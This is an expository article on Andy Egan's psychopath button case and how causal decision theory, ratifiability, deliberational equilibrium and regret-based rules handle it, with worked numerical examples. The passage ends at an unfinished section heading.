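# Egan's psychopath button and causal decision theory

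## The psychopath button and why causal decision theory seems to say "press"

The psychopath button is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what it is rational to do, given what a person believes and wants. Paul must decide whether to press a button that would kill every psychopath. He thinks the world would be much better without psychopaths. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would far rather live alongside psychopaths than die. Pressing would not turn him into a psychopath, since he either is one already or isn't.

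The case comes from Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, which circulated as a preprint in 2005 and appeared in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007. Egan got the idea from the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell. Egan says nearly everyone who hears the case thinks pressing would be irrational. But causal decision theory (CDT), the most widely held theory among philosophers who distinguish it from its main rival, seems to recommend pressing. Egan concluded that CDT is false.

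### Credence, utility and the two formulas

CDT and its rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), both use credences and utilities. A credence, written Cr, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone with credence 0.3 in rain is 30% confident of rain. A utility is a number representing how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a credence that the outcome will come about. Under both theories, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but the theories differ in which credences they use to calculate it.

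The choice of credences matters even in ordinary decisions. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student decides not to study because she reasons that, whether she passes or fails her exam, she will have had more fun if she didn't study. She forgets that studying makes passing more likely. If her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and only 0.2 if she doesn't, then on Schwarz's utilities studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6. EDT and CDT agree about her because studying is both evidence that she will pass and a cause of her passing. They can disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

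To state the difference exactly, Egan borrows the notion of a dependency hypothesis from David Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981, reprint 1988). A dependency hypothesis, K, fully states how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. Egan treats it as a long list of conditionals like "if I were to do A, then P would happen". Only two kinds of dependency hypothesis matter for Paul: those on which pressing the button would kill him along with the other psychopaths, and those on which it would kill the psychopaths and leave him alive. He does not know which kind is true, and nothing he does now can change which one is.

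Write v(K and A) for the value of doing A when K is true. The two theories then give an act A these values, adding up over all the Ks:

EDT: V(A) = Σ Cr(K given A) × v(K and A)

CDT: V(A) = Σ Cr(K) × v(K and A)

The dispute is entirely about the words "given A". Under EDT, the agent supposes that she does A, lets that supposition change her beliefs about which K is true, and then does the sum. Under CDT, she uses her present, unconditional credences, which are the same for every act. Egan roughly summarises EDT as favouring the act you would be happiest to learn you had done, and CDT as favouring the act most likely to bring about good results.

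### Why many philosophers left EDT

Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smoking and cancer go together because a lesion causes both, not because smoking causes cancer. Susan would enjoy smoking whether or not she is going to get cancer. Egan, like most writers on the case, thinks it is obvious that she should smoke.

Schwarz works through a version of this case (with a gene in place of the lesion) in which the utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for abstaining without cancer, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for abstaining with cancer. Suppose Susan's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so she should abstain. Under CDT, the two dependency hypotheses are that she will get cancer whatever she does and that she will escape it whatever she does. If her credence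 in the first is p, smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 10p and abstaining −10p, so smoking is better by 1 whatever p is.

The objection to EDT is that Susan would be giving up a pleasure to avoid bad news about something already settled. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". A realistic lesion would work by producing a desire to smoke, which Susan could notice. Once she had noticed it, smoking would give her no further evidence that she had the lesion, so EDT would permit smoking too. Still, cases like Susan's persuaded many philosophers, including Egan, to become causal decision theorists.

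### The Murder Lesion and Egan's argument

In Egan's other main case, the lesion has a different effect. Mary is debating whether to shoot Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she shoots and hits, but very badly if she misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life. If she doesn't shoot, life will go on tolerably. She has trained, her gun is accurate, and she thinks that if she were to shoot, she would very likely hit. But she also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and spoils their aim when they fire. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

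Egan sets the utilities at 10 for a hit, −10 for a miss and 0 for not shooting. (James Joyce (2012) uses a harsher version, in which shooting with the lesion has a utility of −30.) Mary's unconditional credence that she would hit if she shot is above 0.5, but her credence in the same conditional, given that she does shoot, is below 0.5. If these credences are, for example, 0.8 and 0.2, CDT uses the first and values shooting at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × −10 = 6, while EDT uses the second and gets −6. These figures are consistent only if Mary thinks it at most 25% likely that she will shoot, and the published text, as quoted in Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), does describe her as fairly confident that she won't.

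Egan holds that when you have two options, it is irrational to choose the one that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He makes an exception for long shots with a big enough prize, but payoffs like Mary's don't qualify. CDT endorses shooting and pressing, both of which this principle rules out. A correct theory of rational choice endorses no irrational acts, so Egan concludes that CDT is not the correct theory.

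CDT runs into trouble in these two cases for the same reason it succeeds with Susan. It ignores what the act would reveal about the agent. This does no harm in Susan's case, because smoking makes her better off by the same amount whether or not she has the lesion. But Mary's lesion determines whether shooting helps or ruins her. CDT therefore leaves out evidence about what her act would cause, and Egan thinks a theory based on doing what you expect to have the best results should use that evidence.

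Egan adds two stranger examples of the same pattern. In one, someone with a time machine wants to save a document lost when the library of Alexandria burned, and is convinced that the past cannot be altered. She could smuggle the document out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. Before deciding, she may well believe that she would succeed if she tried to prevent it, since she has good equipment and able accomplices. But she knows the fire took place, so any attempt she actually makes will fail. In the other example, an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, and poisoning the neighbours' dogs is pointless. Egan argues that CDT favours the doomed plan in both examples because unconditional credences leave out the knowledge that it will fail.

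The evidence that shooting and pressing are irrational consists of intuitions, which Egan collected informally from colleagues and audiences. He reports that some people lack the intuition about the Murder Lesion, while nearly everyone has it about the button, and he points out that he needs only one working counterexample. The argument has therefore relied mostly on the button. *Problems for Decision Theories*, a 2008 blog post, makes explicit that the cases also require the agent to have imperfect access to his own mind. If Paul could find out by introspection whether he was a psychopath, he would learn nothing new from pressing, and the puzzle would disappear.

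Egan did not return to EDT because he still thought it was wrong about Susan. He also considered and rejected a repair based on ratifiability, which is explained below. He wrote of CDT, "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place."

### The button in numbers

Egan gave the button no figures. Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, supplied them, and renamed the agent Johnny. Johnny's utilities are these:

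| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Johnny thinks he is very unlikely to be a psychopath (Cr(psychopath) = 0.01). But he would take pressing the button as strong evidence that he is one (Cr(psychopath given press) = 0.9), and refraining as proof that he isn't (Cr(psychopath given refrain) = 0).

CDT calculates the value of pressing using the unconditional probability that Johnny is a psychopath, 0.01, which gives 0.01 × −100 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. EDT uses the probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses, 0.9, which gives 0.9 × −100 + 0.1 × 10 = −89. Refraining is worth 0 whether or not Johnny is a psychopath, so CDT favours pressing and EDT favours refraining.

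Arntzenius, unlike most of Egan's informants, had no strong intuition about what Johnny should do. He could imagine a causal decision theorist arguing that pressing is only a sign of psychopathy and doesn't cause it, so Johnny should disregard the sign and press. But it bothered him that CDT's advice reverses once Johnny decides to follow it. Suppose Johnny uses CDT, decides to press, and is certain that he will, but hasn't pressed yet. His credence that he is a psychopath should rise to 0.9. If he repeats the CDT calculation with this new credence, pressing is worth −89. (Arntzenius's paper prints −80, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Johnny has learned nothing between the two calculations except his own decision.

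### Ratifiability and decision instability

Johnny's decision lacks a property that Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once you suppose that you have decided on it. Jeffrey used the idea to improve EDT. Paul Weirich and William Harper later combined it with the causal formula, so that the expected utility in the definition is causal expected utility.

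Pressing fails the test, as the second calculation showed, and refraining fails too. If Johnny becomes certain that he will refrain, his credence that he is a psychopath drops to 0, and pressing then looks like a gain of 10 with no risk.

| Johnny's state of mind | Cr(psychopath) | CDT value of pressing | CDT value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, as first described | 0.01 | 8.9 | 0 |
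| Certain that he will press | 0.9 | −89 | 0 |
| Certain that he will refrain | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Pressing and refraining are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, about 0.09. Pressing is better below that figure and refraining is better above it, but deciding to press raises his credence above 1/11 and deciding to refrain lowers it below. This is an example of decision instability, in which leaning towards any act gives the agent evidence that another act is better.

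This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, the best-known case that divides EDT from CDT. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing in it if she foresaw that you would also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. CDT favours taking both, since the contents are already fixed. Once you decide to take both, you will believe that the opaque box is empty, but you will still be a thousand dollars better off than if you took it alone. The choice is therefore ratifiable, as is Susan's choice to smoke. A causal decision theorist who accepts both answers can't simply extend the same defence to pressing the button.

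Causal decision theorists had known about instability from the start. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, one of the founding papers of CDT, Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) retell an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was for Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death draws up his appointment book weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book lists the city he is in. Settling on either city gives him reason to think the book lists that one, which makes the other look safer, so neither choice is ratifiable.

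Reed Richter (1984) made the problem asymmetric by adding a small incentive against travel, and used such cases to argue against CDT. Weirich (1985) ruled out an obvious escape, tossing a coin to become unpredictable. In his variant, Death would know that the man had randomised and would break off his rounds to find him wherever he was.

Egan's button has the same structure as these older cases, but it poses a different problem for CDT. In the original Damascus story, the two cities are on a par. If CDT can't recommend one over the other, that is uncomfortable but contradicts no firm judgement about where the man should go. In the button case, most people firmly judge that one should refrain from pressing.

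The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* defends versions of CDT that include a ratifiability requirement, arguing that they take account of what an act reveals. This is right about pressing, since a rule that allows only ratifiable acts forbids Johnny to press. But the rule also forbids him to refrain, and he has no third option. The entry treats what to do when no act is ratifiable as an open problem.

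The 8.9 is also peculiar because it assumes that Johnny is almost 99% sure he won't press, even though CDT then recommends pressing. His credence that he is a psychopath must equal 0.9 times his credence that he will press, because refraining would rule out psychopathy. For the product to be 0.01, his credence that he will press must be 1/90. Schwarz argues in the blog post *CDT for reflective agents* that if pressing were rational and Johnny knew himself to be rational, he would expect to press, and so could not be so confident that he isn't a psychopath. CDT therefore favours pressing only if Johnny doesn't expect to follow its advice and keeps using his old credences after deciding to follow it.

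## Deliberating before choosing: the replies of Arntzenius and Joyce

By CDT's formula, pressing is worth 8.9 to Johnny before he decides and −89 once he is sure that he will press. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both reply to Egan that Johnny should let his inclinations change his beliefs a little at a time, until neither changes any more, rather than jump from one figure to the other. Both take their model of this process from Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990).

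### The deliberation, step by step

In Skyrms's model, Johnny has credences about what he will do as well as about whether he is a psychopath. He first calculates each act's causal expected utility from his present credences and compares it with the "status quo", which is the average of the acts' utilities, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to perform each one. He then raises his credence that he will perform the act that beats the status quo, but only somewhat, and lowers his credence in the alternative. This changes his credence that he is a psychopath, so he must recalculate the utilities.

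Since Cr(psychopath) always equals 0.9 × Cr(press), the value of pressing is:

10 − 110 × Cr(psychopath) = 10 − 99 × Cr(press)

The model leaves open how far Johnny moves in each round. The steps below are only an illustration.

| Cr(press) | Cr(psychopath) | Value of pressing | Johnny's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 8.9 | Raise Cr(press) |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 5.05 | Raise it again |
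| 0.15 | 0.135 | −4.85 | Lower it |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.1 | Raise it very slightly |
| 10/99 (about 0.101) | 1/11 (about 0.091) | 0 | Stop |

In the last row, pressing and refraining are both worth 0, so Johnny has no reason to adjust his credences. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of credence that further reflection on his evaluations would not change. He thinks he will probably refrain, even though he rates the two acts equally.

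Arntzenius prints slightly different figures, 10/110 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. With those credences, pressing would still be worth (9 × −100 + 101 × 10)/110 = 1, and Johnny would keep raising his credence that he will press. Arntzenius seems to have used 1/11, the correct credence in being a psychopath, as the credence in pressing, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

### Arntzenius on regret

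Arntzenius wants Johnny to end up in equilibrium because of a maxim he names after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. The maxim is that a rational person cannot foresee that she will regret her decision. He supports it with an analogy. If a friend shared all your beliefs and desires, then learned something you don't know, and could advise you how to act but not tell you what she had learned, you should surely take her advice. Your better-informed future self is like that friend, so what you expect her to favour should guide you now.

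Arntzenius thinks EDT also violates the maxim, so he doesn't simply adopt it and tell Johnny to refrain. His example is a small Newcomb problem with $1 in one box, either $10 or nothing in the other, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Under EDT, taking only the uncertain box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. But the agent knows that if she saw the contents before her choice took effect, she would value taking both boxes $1 more than taking only the uncertain one, whatever she saw.

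CDT avoids this trouble with the boxes but not with the button, where Johnny will regret whichever act he settles on. Arntzenius therefore borrows the "mixed decision" from game theory, in which a player chooses probabilities for her acts instead of choosing an act. For Arntzenius, you make a mixed decision when you finish deliberating with certain credences about what you will do. Johnny doesn't have to toss a coin. People seldom have a suitable randomising device, and giving Johnny one would add options, which would change the problem. If Johnny is rational, he finishes deliberating with credence 10/99 that he will press.

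Arntzenius argues that, under mild assumptions, every decision problem has such a resting place. An updating rule takes one set of credences and returns another. If there are finitely many acts and situations, and small changes in the input credences produce only small changes in the output, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule returns at least one set of credences unchanged. For a single credence, a graph of the new value against the old, both running from 0 to 1, is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal, where the two values are equal.

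The argument doesn't cover predictors whose behaviour changes discontinuously, such as one who pays you only if you finish deliberating without being certain what you will do. Arntzenius replies that the laws of nature are plausibly continuous, so no physical system could be such a predictor. The theorem shows only that an equilibrium exists, and a given process of deliberation might not reach it. In the end Arntzenius treats the process as an aid that an ideally rational person would not need. Such a person, he says, would be in equilibrium all along, and in the one with the highest utility if there were several.

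Arntzenius admits that his view evaluates Johnny's credences about what he will do, but not what he does. If Johnny has the right credences and then presses, the theory provides no grounds for criticising him. Arntzenius calls this "odd, to say the least". It also makes the view an awkward reply to Egan, whose complaint was about pressing.

### Joyce on free evidence

*Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2011, in print 2012) arrives at the same kind of equilibrium without the maxim about regret. Joyce distinguishes evaluating an act from acting on the evaluation. For example, a blackjack player has a seven face up and a second card face down, which she can look at for free. Without looking, she puts her chance of holding at least 17 at 0.4, so asking for another card has the higher expected payoff. Her calculation is correct, but she would be foolish to act on it before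 looking at her card.

The principle behind this, which Joyce calls Full Information, is that you should act on your evaluations only if they reflect all the evidence that is freely available to you and relevant to what your acts would cause. Your own evaluations can be evidence of this kind. When Johnny notices that pressing looks best to him, he learns something about whether he will press, and so about whether he is a psychopath. If he acts on the 8.9, he ignores this freely available evidence.

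Joyce works this out for the Murder Lesion. He supposes that 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without the lesion, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Missing has a utility of −30, hitting 10 and not shooting 0. Before any reflection, shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so CDT seems to recommend it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. As the agent notices that she favours shooting, she should become more confident that she will shoot and that she has the lesion. Shooting is worth 10 − 40 × Cr(lesion), where Cr(lesion) is her credence that she has the lesion. Her deliberation settles when this credence is 0.25. Shooting and refraining are then both worth 0, and Joyce concludes that both are permissible.

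The answer would be different if her inclinations were not evidence about the lesion. Joyce imagines a chance device in the brain that, at the moment of choice, causes the lesion one time in five. Shooting would still be worth 2 however long she thought about it, and he thinks she should shoot, just as she should if her only worry were a gun that misfired one time in five.

In the original case, whichever act she chooses, she will afterwards wish she had chosen the other. Joyce denies that this rules either act out. Foreseen regret matters when you learn something from it that lowers an act's expected utility now. If an expert warns you that you will deeply regret eating a bhut jolokia pepper, you learn that eating it would be horrible, so you don't eat it. But at equilibrium the agent with the gun has already taken her possible regrets into account. Suppose, for simplicity, that all and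 only shooters have the lesion, so that her credence that she will shoot is also 0.25. She will value shooting at −30 if she decides to shoot and at 10 if she decides to refrain. Weighted by her credences, the average is 0.25 × −30 + 0.75 × 10 = 0, which is the value she already gives shooting. Joyce thinks a further deduction for regret would count it twice.

She also can't be sure that her regret would be warranted, which for Joyce means that it would survive learning all the relevant facts. At equilibrium she thinks it 25% likely that she has the lesion, in which case she would be right to regret shooting, and 75% likely that she lacks it, in which case she would be right to regret refraining. Shooting would leave her worse off by 30 if she has the lesion, and refraining would leave her worse off by 10 if she lacks it, so the expected loss from either choice is 7.5.

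Joyce and Arntzenius therefore agree about where deliberation should end but disagree about what this shows about CDT. Arntzenius thinks instability exposes a fault in the theory, whereas Joyce thinks permitting either act is the correct answer. Arntzenius adds an equilibrium requirement to CDT, but Joyce thinks CDT included it from the start, because an agent who is not in equilibrium still has free evidence to use. If avoiding regret conflicted with maximising expected utility on full information, Joyce would maximise expected utility.

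### Pressing is still permissible

Joyce's argument is the better reply to Egan's figure of 8.9, because it explains why a causal decision theorist shouldn't act on that figure, and it still evaluates acts. But Joyce's theory permits pressing the button at equilibrium, and most people judge that pressing is irrational.

Joyce gives little weight to such intuitions. He cites decades of psychological research on errors that persist even when people reflect, and suspects that refraining appeals because it looks like the status quo. To test this, he redescribes the Murder Lesion so that the despot is on his way to kill ten innocent people. This subtracts 10 from the utility of every outcome, so refraining now has a utility of −10, hitting 0 and missing −40. The change makes no difference to the decision under CDT or EDT, but he says some people no longer feel comfortable refraining. Solomon,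 in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses risk aversion to defend CDT in the Frustrater, a newer unstable case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that includes an attractive safe option. Solomon extends the defence to several other unstable cases, but accepts that it can't solve all of CDT's problems.

Framing may well explain some of the reluctance to shoot. It is a less convincing explanation of the reluctance to press, which has the obvious reason that nine out of ten people who press will die.

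The permission to shoot is even harder to accept when the lesion and shooting are more strongly correlated. Joyce considers a version of Murder Lesion in which 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1% of people without it do. He still holds that shooting is permissible, because although shooters will almost always miss, people who refrain will almost always waste an excellent chance to kill the despot, and at equilibrium these considerations cancel out.

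Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that rational agents who finish deliberating with a given credence that they will perform an act should perform it about that often. This is a problem for Joyce's answer to the Murder Lesion. Suppose again that all and only shooters have the lesion. A quarter of the agents who follow his theory will then shoot and get −30, and the rest will get 0, so they will average −7.5. Someone who always refrains gets 0. In Joyce's calculation, a possible gain of 7.5 from shooting without the lesion offsets the −7.5, but nobody without the lesion shoots, so nobody receives that gain. Likewise, if people like Johnny press the button 10/99 of the time, they average 10/99 × −89, or about −9, even though each act is worth 0 at equilibrium.

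Causal decision theorists face a similar objection in Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box end up richer. They answer that anyone who takes both boxes would have done worse by taking one. A shooter with the lesion can't give this answer, since refraining would have been better for her. The objection from average outcomes is therefore more serious here than in Newcomb's problem, although it applies more to the high rate of shooting in the Murder Lesion than to the button. Soares and Levinstein, who defend a rival theory, think Joyce's version of CDT gets the button nearly right, because it leaves only a small chance of pressing.

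They think Arif Ahmed's (2014) Random Coin case is fatal to this version. The case adds an option to Death in Damascus. Surviving is worth $1,000 to you. You can go to either city for free, or pay $1 to have a truly random coin flip determine the city. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin, but he can only guess how it will land. If you buy it, you have an even chance of living. If you don't, Death predicts your city perfectly and you will certainly die.

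Buying the coin seems plainly right, but CDT values it at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. Death is in one city or the other, so the values of going to Damascus and going to Aleppo add up to 1,000 whatever the agent's credences are, and at least one of them is 500 or more. An agent who follows CDT therefore doesn't spend a dollar on the coin, and she dies. A causal decision theorist can insist that one of the cities really is safe, but at equilibrium the agent values each city at 500 while being certain that she won't survive without the coin. Soares and Levinstein leave open whether some other version of CDT would tell her to buy it.

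### Do mixed decisions avoid regret?

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal doesn't even avoid regret. It assumes that a mixed decision is worth the weighted average of what its component acts are worth, and Plommer thinks this is often false. Suppose an animal shelter is about to send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. An even-money bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. A friend suggests that you bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Since the brothers belong to the same species, you are sure to lose, even though either bet would be fair by itself.

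Pressing is similarly correlated with psychopathy. Plommer sets the credence in psychopathy at 0.95 given pressing and 0.05 given refraining, so the equilibrium credence in pressing is 1/22, at which pressing and refraining are each worth 0. But if Paul chooses to press with a chance of 1/22, he is probably a psychopath if he presses, so the mixed decision is worth about −4.3. Once he has made it, he would rather press for certain or refrain for certain. Plommer shows that every other mixture has the same problem, as long as Paul's act remains evidence about his psychopathy however he came to perform it. Mixing works against a predictor who can foresee the probabilities you choose but not the resulting act.

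Arntzenius could keep his claim about which credences are rational, but would have to give up the promise of a decision without regrets. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's view that pressing and refraining are both permissible, but rejects Joyce's claim that any mixture of the two is too. It is still unclear how Paul can carry out either act. If he sees his hand moving towards the button, he will become more confident that he is a psychopath and will want to stop.

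### Other ways to defend CDT

Schwarz accepts that CDT sometimes recommends a state of indecision instead of an act. In his version, a psychopath who presses gets −90 and only psychopaths press, so the agent should be 90% inclined to refrain and 10% inclined to press. Ahmed argues that CDT is nevertheless committed to pressing. He adds a second button, B, to the original button, A. B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and isn't evidence of psychopathy. If the alternative is doing nothing, the agent should press B. If the agent must press one of the two, CDT recommends A, which saves the fee. So A should be better than doing nothing.

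Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on the other options, because they affect what you expect to do. If you must choose between A and B, you will expect to press A and conclude that you are a psychopath, so pressing A will be worth −90. If you can do nothing instead, pressing A will be worth 0. Ahmed also asks how you could be 90% confident of refraining if you were indifferent. Schwarz points out that someone who is indifferent between two piles of hay can still resolve to take one, and suggests that in unstable cases a process below conscious reasoning may select the act.

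Armendt thinks that CDT needs no rule about equilibrium. It always endorses whatever has the highest expected utility given the agent's current beliefs. He thinks Egan took CDT's endorsement at the start and applied it to a later decision, after the agent's beliefs had changed. The intuition against shooting comes from stopping after one step of deliberation, when another step would make shooting look good again. Deliberation also takes time, and it can be rational to stop early. An agent who sees that she is heading for a tie can "just pick". This advice is easier to follow than an instruction to calculate one's equilibrium credences, but it means that CDT endorses pressing if Johnny acts at once on his initial beliefs. Given those beliefs, Armendt doesn't find this counterintuitive, but Egan's supporters will.

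In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) tries to show that a rational causal decision theorist will refrain. He replaces the psychopaths with androids and supposes that decision theory evaluates intentions, not acts. Lil is 99% confident that she is human, and pressing a button that deactivates all androids is worth 4 to her. But once she intends to press, she becomes 99% confident that she is an android, and pressing is worth −94. According to Bales, rational people reconsider an intention when much more is at stake than when they formed it. Lil's life is now at stake, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. She doesn't reconsider again, because now she could lose only the chance to get rid of the androids. If she foresees all this, she won't bother to form the intention to press.

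This defence gives the answer that most people want. But if Lil applied CDT again after deciding to refrain, she would be confident that she was human and would prefer to press. Only her habits of reconsideration prevent this, and Bales holds that CDT doesn't evaluate habits. He supports his rule about them with examples such as a man who resolves while sober not to drive home drunk.

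## Decision rules that compare how much each choice would be regretted

Joyce permits pressing because he thinks expected utility already takes foreseen regret into account. Other philosophers compare the regrets directly. Johnny will regret either choice, but his regret will be 89 if he presses and only 10 if he refrains.

### Choosing only ratifiable acts

Ratificationism, the rule that you may choose only ratifiable acts, ignores how much you would regret an act. It rules out any act you would regret at all, whether you would lose a penny or your life. Schwarz describes it as a popular addition to CDT in the early 1980s, but it forbids both of Johnny's options. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, allows that Death in Damascus may be a paradox in which no choice is rational. He denies that the psychopath button is such a paradox, because it is plainly rational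 not to press it.

A ratificationist therefore needs an account of cases where no act is ratifiable. Schwarz usually appeals to a stable state of indecision, but in *Decision problems without equilibria* he admits that some problems have no such state either, and that he isn't sure what to say about them.

Egan considered a different fallback, which he called lexical ratificationism. It requires you to choose a ratifiable option if there is one, and to follow EDT otherwise. Susan therefore smokes, because smoking is ratifiable, while Johnny follows EDT and refrains.

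Egan rejected the rule because of the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, a kind of case he credited to Anil Gupta. You can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Most cigar smokers have a medical condition that would make cigarettes better for them than cigars, and most cigarette smokers have one that would make cigars better for them than cigarettes. Both conditions would make not smoking very harmful. Non-smokers do best by not smoking. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option, so the rule requires it. But if you are inclined towards cigars, you may have a reason to switch to cigarettes, and not smoking seems to be the only option that is clearly a mistake.

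A choice between three shells, which Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, takes from Skyrms, has the same structure and comes with figures. A perfect predictor has arranged the money as follows:

| | She foresaw F | She foresaw G | She foresaw H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Take shell G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take shell H | $0 | $10 | $9 |

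Whichever of G and H you take, you will wish you had taken the other. Only F is ratifiable. If you take G, you miss a dollar that was under H, but you do $8 better than you would have with F.

*Problems for Decision Theories* raises a doubt about Gupta's case. Your final decision, not your initial leaning, is the evidence about the medical condition. So if ratificationism persuades you not to smoke, you gain strong evidence that you have neither condition, and not smoking is probably best for you. Egan answered that we also use decision theory to criticise other people's choices, and that it would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker he should have been a non-smoker when not smoking would probably have harmed him.

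Egan thought no kind of ratificationism would avoid these problems. A later version is designed to give the intuitive answers in Susan's case, the button case and the three-option case. Another approach replaces the yes-or-no test of whether an act is ratifiable with a measure of how far it falls short.

### Measuring the shortfall

Gallow thinks EDT is right to consider what an act would reveal, but that it considers the wrong news. If taking one box is a sign that it contains a million dollars, that is news about what the world has already provided, and you should ignore it. You should not ignore news about how much your act would improve on the alternative. For two acts, A and B, Gallow measures this as:

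Improvement of A over B, supposing A = Σ Cr(K given A) × [v(K and A) − v(K and B)]

You then calculate the improvement of B over A, supposing B, and prefer the act with the larger improvement. Gallow doesn't apply this rule to the psychopath button, but it is easy to do. The last row below is his example, in which surviving is worth 10. Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus if you go there, and 60% likely to be in Aleppo if you go there.

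| Choice | Improvement, supposing the first act | Improvement, supposing the second act | Preferred act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press or refrain | −89 | −10 | Refrain |
| Take both boxes or one (Newcomb's problem) | +1,000 | −1,000 | Both |
| Smoke or abstain (Susan) | +1 | −1 | Smoke |
| Aleppo or Damascus | −2 | −8 | Aleppo |

According to Gallow, David James Barnett reached the same rule for choices between two acts in his manuscript *Graded Ratifiability*. In the button case, refraining comes much closer to being ratifiable than pressing does.

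The rule doesn't use Johnny's credence that he will press. CDT does, and this is Gallow's main complaint about it. In his version of Death in Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo if you are less than 80% confident that you will go there and Damascus if you are more confident than that, so its advice changes once you take it. Gallow finds this disturbing because the change is so predictable. You already knew what you would learn about Death's whereabouts by deciding on Aleppo, so you could have taken that into account from the start.

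Gallow finds a similar fault in cases where choosing an option makes it look better. Suppose a fairy godmother, who predicts as reliably as Death, has left cake in whichever city she predicted you would visit. CDT now favours Aleppo only if you begin more than 80% confident that you will go there. If five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one to Damascus, and you start out thinking you are equally likely to take each road, CDT favours every Aleppo road over the Damascus road. With one road to each city, it would favour Damascus. Gallow also cites, without endorsing, separate arguments against CDT's instability from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*.

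### Wedgwood's benchmark

Wedgwood starts from a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes he did not live in such dark times, and Gandalf replies that all we have to decide is what to do with the time we are given. Wedgwood takes the "time" to be everything about your situation that you can't affect. Your decision should depend only on how your options compare within that situation, not on whether the situation is good or bad.

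Wedgwood agrees with EDT, however, that you should use credences conditional on your choice, and he argues for this by analogy with belief. It may be true that it is raining and you don't believe that it is, but you can't rationally believe this whole proposition, since it would be false if you did. Whether to believe a proposition depends on how likely it is, given that you believe it. He thinks that whether to choose an act likewise depends on how good it is likely to be, given that you choose it.

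His benchmark theory combines these two ideas. In each state, the benchmark is the average value of your options, and each option's score is how far its value lies above or below that average. You then weight each option's scores by your credences in the states, given that you choose that option. If Johnny is a psychopath, the benchmark is −50, and if he isn't, it is 5.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath | Weighted score |
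|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −50 | +5 | 0.9 × −50 + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5 |
| Refrain | +50 | −5 | 0 × 50 + 1 × −5 = −5 |

Johnny should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, you should take both boxes, because doing so is $500 above the benchmark whether or not the million is there, while taking one is $500 below. With two options, the average is midway between them, so the scores are always half of Gallow's figures.

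The answer to the button case depends on using the average. If Johnny instead measures from the best option in each state, he gets the expected regret, and pressing scores −90 and refraining −10. If he measures from the worst, he gets what Wedgwood calls relief, and pressing scores 1 and refraining 0, so he should press. Wedgwood rejects both extremes because relief doesn't penalize an act for being much worse than the alternative, and regret doesn't credit it for being much better.

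Comparing shortfalls can also leave an agent with less money. In one of Wedgwood's examples, a predictor fills two boxes and he must take one. If she predicted that he would take the left box, it contains $100 and the right one $120. If she predicted that he would take the right box, it contains $500 and the left one $1,000. He is certain that her prediction is correct. Taking the left box would get him $20 less than the other box holds, and taking the right would get him $500 less, so he takes the left and gets $100, while people who take the right get $500. He is happy with this result, but reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagree. Neither box is ratifiable, so lexical ratificationism favours the right one.

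### When there are more than two options

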